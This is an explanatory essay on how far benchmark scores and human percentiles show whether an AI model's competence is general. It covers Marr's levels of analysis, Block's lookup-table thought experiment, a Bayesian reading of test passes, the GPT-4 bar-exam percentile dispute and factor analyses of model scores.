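# What benchmark performance shows about how an AI model solves problems, and how to test whether its competence is general

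## Benchmark scores, human percentiles and competence

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The problems can be school mathematics, programming tasks, law-exam questions or visual puzzles. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of problems the model got right. Many of these models are large language models, which produce text piece by piece using billions of numerical settings adjusted during training.

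Researchers often compare a model's score with the scores of people who took the same test. A model that does as well as most of them may have the ability those people used. It may also have memorized answers to near-copies of the problems in its training data, or learned some quirk of the test that gives the answers away. All of these can produce the same score, so telling them apart requires other evidence. The first step is to be clear about what a score and a percentile are.

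### What a percentile measures

A model's human percentile is the percentage of a stated group of people whose score the model exceeds on the same test. If 1,000 people take a test and the model outscores 920 of them, the calculation is

100 × 920 / 1,000 = 92,

and the model is at the 92nd percentile of that group.

A human percentile ranks a model's score against the scores of a group of people, which discards most of the information in those scores. An accuracy of 60% could put a model at the 92nd percentile on a hard test and at the 10th on an easy one. A model that outscores 920 of 1,000 people gets the same percentile whether it beats the best of those 920 by one point or by thirty. The percentile also depends on who is in the group. If the 1,000 people were replaced with 1,000 who work in the subject, the model might outscore only 400 of them with the same answers.

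The percentile also has sampling error. If the 1,000 people are a random sample of some population, a measured percentile of 92 has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way (at the usual 95% level) as an estimate of the model's rank in that population. With 100 people, the margin is about 5 points. Testing more people narrows the margin but doesn't show how the model got its answers. The percentile is calculated only from scores, so identical answer sheets get the same percentile even if one was copied from a stolen key.

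### Percentiles as grades for AI

Percentiles have nonetheless become a way of grading AI systems, in particular of measuring how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does on a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly limited set. The performance levels, with some of the narrow systems that the paper places at each, are these:

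| Level | Standard | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | grammar checkers |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
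| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group has the skill in question. For writing in English, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level as a general system, a model must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Level 1 overall. Those models are now several generations old. The scale is still incomplete because Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high.

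The first row of the table puts calculator software at Level 0 because it is not AI. On performance alone it would be at Level 5 beside Stockfish, since it beats every human at sums. The grading therefore depends partly on the kind of system, although one of the paper's principles is to look at capabilities and not at processes.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from the same laboratory, is more specific about the testing. Its Cognitive Framework divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the others at once.

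Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first run the AI system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private, to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. An independent party should audit the tasks and results, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score. The evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. Finally, the evaluators compute the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles instead of one overall grade.

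A percentile on one of these scales does not translate into the other. Most adults cannot write a mathematical proof, so a system could pass the median of a representative sample with a rather poor proof and still rank near the bottom of adults who have the skill. (Which people make a fair comparison for a machine is a difficult matter in its own right.)

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such a profile is uncertain. Tasks may be badly written, a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, and a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the capacity it is said to measure. They also do not treat the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as proof of human-level generality, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, since many of the tests do not exist yet. *Measuring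 progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the public announcement of the framework, offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The framework's stated aim is to rate what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. I expect that neutrality to be hard to maintain, and the paper does not always maintain it. Its definition of reasoning says that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. By that definition, two systems could give identical answers on a logic test, and so have the same percentile, even though only one of them reasoned. The paper describes a similar problem with tools. A system that looks up historical dates on the internet gets them right, but the test no longer measures its memory.

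### Performance, competence and mechanism

Suppose a multiple-choice test includes the sum 47 + 38, with the options 83, 85, 86 and 91. There are several ways to arrive at 85.

- A stored table: go to the row for 47 and the column for 38, and read off the entry.
- The last digit: 7 + 8 ends in 5, and only one option ends in 5.
- Carrying: 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so write 8.

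Performance is what a system does on a test, and here it is the same for all three systems. Competence is the underlying capacity that the test is meant to measure, presumably the ability to add. The mechanism is the procedure by which a system gets from the problem to its answer, and each of the three uses a different one. The last-digit method fails when there are no answer options. A table of two-digit sums has no entry for 347 + 38, while carrying gives 385 with no new instructions. The last-digit method is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the test's items but fails on other problems of the same family.

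Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) compares how much space the table and the procedure need on a larger scale. He imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book, receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One possible book stores the sum of every such list and needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries, more than there are atoms in the universe. Another, about the size of a pamphlet, contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition, whereas someone using the giant book only looks up answers.

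Performance can also fall short of competence. A child who knows how to carry may still get a sum wrong by misreading 38 as 33. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to AI: a model's result on one test cannot prove that it has a capacity or that it lacks one. In the book's example, a language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the format a test demands, yet assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

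### What a system computes and how

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of this separation in his book *Vision* (1982). He also used addition as his example, performed by a supermarket cash register, and distinguished three levels at which one can explain such a machine.

The computational level covers what the machine does and why. In Marr's example, a cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition. They hold whether the numbers are written in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary.

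The algorithmic level covers a way of representing the numbers and a procedure for getting from input to output. A cash register typically uses Arabic numerals and carrying. The implementational level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil and a transistor-based register can follow the same algorithm using very different hardware.

In these terms, a benchmark score is evidence about the computational level, and only for the inputs on the test. The table and the carrying procedure give the same answers to two-digit sums but differ at the algorithmic level. An engineer can find out which one a cash register uses by checking its design. A language model has no such design, because automatic tuning on large datasets sets its billions of parameters, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

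Behaviour can still be evidence of which algorithm a system uses. Marr observed that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had used this to compare two algorithms they wrote for stereo matching, the task of pairing up points in the images from the left and right eyes to recover depth. Both algorithms did the same computation, but experiments on human perception counted against the first as an account of the brain and in favour of something like the second. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to AI. It treats systematic errors as one source of evidence about a model's algorithm, and places the study of the model's artificial neurons and circuits at the implementational level.

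### General with respect to which problems

General competence is a capacity that holds across a stated family of problems, including ones unlike those met in training. Whether a method is general therefore depends on which family is stated. For sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, a table with 10,000 entries is as accurate as adding digit by digit and carrying, so no question from that family can distinguish the two methods. If the family includes whole numbers of any length, carrying is still general, but the table is a shortcut that works only for the sums it contains.

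Carrying works only for some addition problems. Someone who knows only the rule for Arabic numerals can't use it to add 47 and 38 when they are written as XLVII + XXXVIII, and the rule doesn't directly apply to 1/2 + 1/3. The claim that a model can add is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of numbers, the notation and how the problems may differ from the training examples. If a model was trained on three-digit sums, success on new three-digit sums supports a weaker claim than success on ten-digit sums would.

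This differs from generality on the Levels of AGI scale, which counts tasks. A system with a separate lookup table for each of a hundred tasks would be broad in that sense, but none of its tables would work on a new item. Morris and colleagues partly guard against such a system by including the ability to learn new skills in the scale and asking testers to keep adding new tasks. How much protection this gives depends on how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

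If a family of problems is very large and the examiner draws from it at random, even a short run of correct answers is strong evidence that a model isn't relying on a lookup table. There are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table with a billion entries would hold one in a hundred billion of them, and a model relying on it would almost certainly fail the first question. If the examiner instead picks sums from textbooks and old exams, correct answers are weaker evidence, because a table built from those sources would contain the same sums.

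## Why a correct answer does not identify the method

Arithmetic is unusual because an examiner can draw new problems at random from an enormous family and know every answer. For most abilities, researchers have only a fixed set of problems and must infer how a model succeeded from the fact that it did. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that this inference is a logical fallacy.

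### The fallacy

The reasoning he objects to has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model used a general method, it would pass the test.
2. The model passed the test.
3. Therefore the model used a general method.

Roitblat writes about general intelligence, but the same invalid argument can be made about any general method: if a system has the method, it will pass the test; it passed the test; therefore, it has the method. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. A system that can carry would pass the multiple-choice sum 47 + 38, but so would a system that only compares last digits. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares the situation to finding cookies missing from a jar, which does not reveal who took them.

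The argument would be valid if its first premise were that a model passes *only* if it uses a general method. Inferring generality from a score therefore requires showing that no other method would pass. Inferring from a failure that a model lacks a general method is valid if such a method guarantees a pass, but general methods rarely do. The child who can carry but misreads 38 as 33 has a general method and still gets the answer wrong.

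Roitblat applies the argument to Winogrande, a 2019 benchmark of commonsense reasoning. It is based on an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the solver must say what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A person gets this right by knowing why councils refuse permits, but a program might do so because its training text associates "feared" more strongly with councilmen and "advocated" with demonstrators.

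Ten models on a public leaderboard scored above 85% on Winogrande, and Roitblat points out that the method each one used can't be determined from the scores. He objects that the benchmark depends on the assumption that word associations could not produce the right answers, which nobody has fully validated. He does not show that any of the ten models relied on such associations.

Roitblat's other main example is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Roitblat imagines a developer who generates every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints and has people label each one with the rules it could illustrate. The model would then only reproduce the labellers' decisions, and people would have done all the abstraction and reasoning.

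This thought experiment does not describe any real system. The largest grids have 30 rows and 30 columns with ten possible colours per cell, which allows 10<sup>900</sup> colourings, so labelling examples to cover them would be hopeless without tight constraints. But the puzzles draw on a short list of basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. If that leaves few enough rules, a developer could cover most of them with labelled examples. Roitblat thinks the number of rules may be small enough, but gives no count.

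Roitblat also describes a case where the method is known. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two sets of six simple drawings and has to say what feature all the drawings in one set share and all those in the other lack. In 2018 S. Kharagorgiev built a system for a simplified version. He first trained its neural network on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. Given five drawings from each set, the system then chose which of two further drawings belonged with the left-hand set. Someone who saw only its results might credit it with open-ended visual reasoning. Roitblat, who knows how it was built, describes it as sorting images into a fixed set of categories, and credits most of its intelligence to Kharagorgiev.

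### How much evidence a pass provides

Roitblat also makes the stronger claim that success on a benchmark "does not provide information about the cause of that success". This does not follow from the fallacy. Wet pavements don't prove that it has rained, since a street-cleaning truck may have gone past, but they make it more likely that it has.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. With two rival explanations, it is simplest in terms of odds:

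odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with a general method / chance of a pass with a shortcut).

Suppose, using invented figures, that before any testing a model is equally likely to use a general method or a shortcut. The general method has a 0.95 probability of passing a test, and the shortcut has a 0.90 probability. On a variant designed to defeat the shortcut, these probabilities fall to 0.85 and 0.15. If the model fails a test, we update the odds between the two methods using their probabilities of failing instead of passing.

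| Results so far | Odds in favour of the general method | Probability of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Passed the test | 1 × 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 | 0.51 |
| Passed the test and the variant | 1.056 × 0.85/0.15 = 5.98 | 0.86 |
| Passed the test, failed the variant | 1.056 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.186 | 0.16 |

The pass on the original test barely changes the probability because both methods nearly always pass. If the two pass rates were equal, the pass would give no information about the method, as Roitblat says. But his claim holds only for tests that the rival methods pass equally often. He also calls for carefully constructed experiments on whether a competence is general. These experiments consist largely of tests that models pass or fail, so they could not help much if a pass never gave information about its cause.

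Repeating the same kind of test adds little evidence. In this example, a model would need to pass about 32 tests like the original to shift the odds as much as one pass on the variant. That figure assumes the results are independent once the method is fixed. But a shortcut that has worked on ten similar tests will probably work on the eleventh, so another pass adds even less.

The result also depends on considering the right alternative methods. Suppose another shortcut passes the original test with probability 0.90 and the variant with probability 0.80, and that all three methods are equally likely at the start. After the model passes both tests, the probability that it uses the general method is about 0.49 instead of 0.86.

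The starting odds matter too. Roitblat considers it extraordinary to claim that current models have the cognitive processes of general intelligence, because their developers trained them to fill in missing text. A reader who agreed might start with odds of 1 to 99. Passing the test and the variant would raise the probability from 1% to about 6%. Passing two more variants, with the same pass rates and independent results, would raise it to 66%. A sceptic who accepts the calculation may therefore need to see the model pass several variants before being convinced.

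### Block's conversation machine

Varying the test questions would not reveal the method of at least one imaginary system. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any conversation of up to an hour without thinking. He was arguing against a view of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block first put the view in the strongest form he could, which was that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means being able to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

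Only a finite number of strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might choose replies that his Aunt Bertha would give.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. The judge types a reply. The machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

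The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, so by the definition it is intelligent. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He plays brilliantly on both boards, but that is no evidence that he is good at chess.

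Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour, however complete, logically guarantees intelligence. He holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine doesn't require a machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also doesn't rule out an intelligent machine, and he expects engineers would build one by giving it general principles of learning and problem solving.

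This machine would pass any conversation test of an hour or less as reliably as a person would, so by Bayes' rule, a pass is no evidence that the judge is talking to a person rather than the machine. The judge needs another reason to rule out the machine, and the obvious one is that nobody could build it.

### The argument from size

Block supplies the numbers for this objection himself. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of these, so there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is refuting a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough for that.

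The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an earlier version of the paper, proposed a stricter definition of intelligence. A system would have to respond sensibly by a method that avoids exponential explosion, in which every extra step of a task multiplies the computation required. Block answers that this is already a condition on internal processing, so accepting it means accepting his main point. The definition may also be too strict. Human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be practical, in which case the definition would count people as unintelligent.

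A lookup table that is logically possible but could never exist cannot explain how a real system succeeds. Levesque describes a giant book of sums that would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, and says that such thought experiments depend on misdirection because they draw attention away from the fact that the book cannot exist.

The table for adding just two ten-digit numbers is much smaller, with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, and in 2009 Levesque judged that a store that size was at the limit of what engineers could build. It would still be far too big for a language model. A model with a trillion parameters (adjustable settings) of two bytes each would have room for only one in every 250 million of the five-byte answers, even if it stored nothing else. If such a model has no calculator and gets most of a random sample of these sums right, it cannot be looking up whole sums in a table.

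That does not yet show that the model can add. Levesque argues that when the table is too big, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, as long as it works for every list of numbers or someone could trivially adapt it to do so. But a test checks only a sample, and a procedure that takes numbers apart can do well on the sample without meeting that condition.

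A procedure could work out each digit of a sum from only the digits in its own column and the two columns to the right. It would need a table of a million entries, one for each combination of six digits. It would go wrong only when a carry has to pass through at least two neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. If every digit is random, it gets about 96% of ten-digit sums right. With one more column, the table grows to 100 million entries and the accuracy rises to 99.7%. This larger version has a 73% chance of getting all of 100 random sums right.

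The three-column version gives 9,999,999,000 for 3,333,333,334 + 6,666,666,666, when the correct answer is 10,000,000,000. It gets only about 64% of random hundred-digit sums right, while carrying works at any length. Random ten-digit sums can therefore rule out the full table, but ruling out local rules like these takes longer numbers or sums chosen for their long chains of carries. A model could also combine several rules of thumb, such as one for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. Researchers have examined the internal computations of trained models to find out which methods the models use.

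Block suggested a similar mixture for conversation. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program had about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The argument from size is much weaker against such a hybrid, because it does not have to store every conversation.

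### Capabilities and processes

Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, for mostly practical reasons. What a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and it matters more for the machine's effects on the world. Researchers have no agreed way of detecting consciousness in a machine, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. The neural networks behind language models also perform well without learning as humans do, which suggests that an AGI need not work like a brain. Morris and colleagues allow that research into models' internal workings may eventually make it possible to measure processes as well.

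Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack. Their framework does not specify which mechanisms a system must use, so it does not prescribe one way of building AI.

Arithmetic offers some support for this neutrality. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> operations. In 1962 Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published a very different procedure that takes on the order of *n*<sup>1.58</sup>, and Levesque observes that it is still clearly multiplication. So an unfamiliar process is not evidence that an ability is missing. Even Roitblat accepts that people who want a computer to play chess or find cancer in X-rays don't much care whether it works the way a human would.

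The main reply is that the process determines what happens on problems outside the test. Roitblat's example is the mutilated checkerboard. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an ordinary board leaves 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino must cover one black square and one red square, but the board has 32 black squares and only 30 red ones.

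Both methods give the correct answer, which is no. On a larger board, the search has to start again with many more arrangements, while counting colours gives the answer immediately. A system that had only memorized "no" would also be right on the larger board, but it would fail if the missing corners were on the same side of the original board. The dominoes would then fit, with three in the shortened row and four in each of the other seven.

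Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a more general case for explanations that refer to mechanism. Yetman argues that at least some of the behaviour of language models depends on representations, which are internal stand-ins for features of the world or of the input. Some researchers hold instead that the models work entirely by memorization and a kind of table look-up with an element of chance. A system can use the information in a representation as a walker uses a map. Representations help to explain robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in conditions, including changes the system never meets. If a street is blocked, a walker with a map can find another route, but one who has memorized a list of turns may be stuck. Knowing which of these a walker is using lets an observer predict how they will cope with a detour before they meet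 one.

For Yetman, behavior can be robust even when it fails. A walker who always holds the map upside down will get lost in a consistent way, and that consistency is also evidence about the walker's method.

The dispute narrows once both sides define "capability". The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose roughly that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it tried. "Reliably" extends the claim beyond the answers a tester happens to see, and "if it tried" allows for a model that has the ability but does not use it on the test. Block similarly distinguished a disposition, which is what a system does when it receives a given input, from a capacity, which is what it would do if its internal state were also suitable. A machine with a blown fuse can lose the disposition to answer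 but keep the capacity.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share similar conditions. Evaluators can apply this definition directly to test results, but it does not mention mechanism. A shortcut that works on every item in a group also produces a stable pattern, so detecting the shortcut depends largely on which conditions the evaluators thought to vary.

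Random sampling can sometimes allow an evaluator to predict a model's performance on new problems without knowing its method. If a hospital tests a program on a random sample of its own X-rays, the result is a good guide to the program's accuracy on other X-rays from the same source, whatever method it uses. But the sample does not represent X-rays from a hospital with different scanners, where it matters whether the program was detecting tumours or some feature peculiar to the first hospital's images.

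## What human test norms assume about the test-taker

Examiners routinely use a person's test score to predict performance on tasks very different from those on the test. A university admits a student after a few hours of questions and expects the result to help predict how well the student will write essays and do laboratory work three years later. This expectation is often reasonable, but it depends on facts about people in general that the score does not contain.

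### Why a high rank tells more about a person

The most important of these facts is that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to have good memories and do well on spatial puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and measure it with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two cognitive tests in human samples at about 0.45 to 0.50.

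Suppose that scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. Someone at the 92nd percentile on the first test is 1.41 standard deviations above average. Their expected score on the second test is half as far above average, at 0.70 standard deviations, which is the 76th percentile. They have a 79% chance of beating the median on the second test. If the correlation were 0, the first score wouldn't help predict the second, and that chance would be 50%.

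In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by a single general intelligence, which he called *g*. Later research, summarised in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found that estimates of *g* from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Researchers still dispute whether *g* is a real thing in the head. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of these processes. Scores on one test predict scores on another equally well if Thomson was right, but only for a person from a population in which the correlations hold.

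People in that population also share limits. A candidate for the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, has a few years to study and forgets much of what they read, so for most people learning the law is easier than memorizing the answers to every question that might come up. Examiners can also leave out abilities that every candidate has, such as remembering a conversation from the day before.

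### Validity and measurement invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Checking it is partly a matter of comparing correlations, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. People who score well on one mathematics test should usually score well on another (convergent validity), and scores on the two tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If they don't, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

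The simplest formal version is the factor model

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of abilities that nobody observes directly, and e is the error specific to each test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. The numbers in L, called loadings, give the weight of each ability in each score. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations among test scores.

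Predictive validity is how well a test's scores forecast something outside the test, such as first-year university marks. A test can have predictive validity even if nobody knows what it measures.

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two groups, so people with equal ability have the same expected score in either group. Suppose arithmetic scores in one group equal 20 + 10 × ability. In a second group, whose members read the questions in a foreign language, scores equal 10 + 10 × ability. A score of 50 means an ability of 3 in the first group and 4 in the second, so comparing raw scores would underrate the second group. In a worse case, the scores in the two groups would depend on different abilities altogether.

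A machine's percentile among human test-takers shows how its score ranks against theirs, whether or not the test measures the same thing in machines and people. Interpreting that percentile as a level of ability assumes that it does, a property called measurement invariance.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had outscored about 90% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use. GPT-4 scored 297. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that this score is near the 90th percentile according to approximate conversions based on February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and these repeat candidates score well below candidates in general.

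Bar examiners do not release results as percentiles, and the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam had not reported one. Fast Company Middle East noted Martínez's suggestion that OpenAI may have inferred the figure itself. Martínez recalculated it for other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | – |
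| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The figures for first-time candidates depend on several statistical assumptions, which Martínez considers conservative. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

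Which row matters depends on the question. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would want the last row, since people who fail the exam can't practise. That row also shows that GPT-4 performed unevenly. It ranked 33 points higher on the whole exam than on the essays, so it must have done much better on the rest, which is mostly multiple choice.

Even an undisputed bar exam percentile would not show that GPT-4 could practise law. A new lawyer who scored at the 48th percentile can probably handle a client's case for months, because law graduates with such scores generally can. To draw the same inference about a language model, researchers would need evidence of how language models' scores on one test relate to their performance on other tasks.

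### A common factor in the scores of AI models

Several researchers have looked for such evidence by treating models like people taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They discarded 85% of the models, mostly for being close variants of others, which left 591 with scores on twelve tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and everyday reasoning.

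Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions and a model does not get tired, so random error weakens the correlations less. The average was still 0.63 on the six shortest tests. None of the twelve tests covered spatial reasoning, which may also matter because a narrower set of tests usually produces a stronger common factor.

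The correlations did not follow the human pattern in detail. Ilić and Gignac had assigned the tests in advance to four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. A factor model with those four abilities under a general factor failed, giving impossible negative variances. The raw correlations show one problem. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, was assigned to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It correlated at only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test assigned to the same ability, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, the pronoun test that Roitblat criticised, which was assigned to reading.

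Ilić and Gignac had no human scores on the same questions, so they could not fully test measurement invariance. They also had to use existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure these four abilities. Still, their results don't support the idea that human ability categories also apply to AI models.

Krakauer examined how much of the common factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Across 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks he used, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of standardized scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of the variation. He then subtracted each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, leaving only how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted, and the share fell to 77%. So a model that scored above its predicted level in mathematics tended to do so in programming and science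 too.

Krakauer also argues that the factor weakened when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Correlations also tend to shrink when the models in a group are close in ability or near the top of the scale, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more specialized.

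Krakauer's other evidence for specialization is that most correlations among the five benchmarks turn negative after he removes the common factor. Much of this follows from arithmetic. The factor weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to about zero, and if one is high, the others have to be low on average. When five variables sum to zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This could reflect two clusters of skills, but 19 models are too few to establish that.

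### Model size and breadth

Larger models tend to score higher on most tests, so the general factor might largely measure model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion.

Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted an S-shaped curve relating each task's score to the number of parameters, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not explain. The average fell to 0.48, about the human figure. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. But the number of parameters is only one aspect of scale, and models also differ in how much text they learned from. Kearns removed models only for incomplete results,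 so close variants of one model may count as many separate models in his data.

Using conventional factor analysis, Kearns found a dominant factor that accounts for 72% of the variation the tasks share. He considers it a stand-in for size, and reports that it breaks up in his own model, which uses S-shaped curves and lets size influence the abilities. The three largest factors in that model account for 41%, 36% and 14%. The change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with the S-shaped curves but without size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve a measure that weighs fit against complexity.

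Kearns also tried to predict each task from the other 18. He fitted the prediction on the lowest-scoring 80% of results and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 with his statistical model and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Predictions from the number of parameters alone had an average error of 3.56 and were worse than both on all 19 tasks. A model's results on other tasks therefore predict its performance on a new task better than its number of parameters does.

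These findings are some evidence of breadth. If language models were collections of separate tricks, each for one test, their programming scores would be poor predictors of their history scores. If larger networks learn more of everything, size is a cause of broad performance and not necessarily a rival explanation. Ilić and Gignac compare size to the density of neurons in animal brains. They leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that the models have already acquired.

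A common factor does not show how models arrive at their answers, though. If three models could only look up answers, and had memorized 20%, 50% and 80% of them in every subject, their scores in any two subjects would correlate perfectly. One factor would account for all the variation in their scores, but none of them could solve a new problem.

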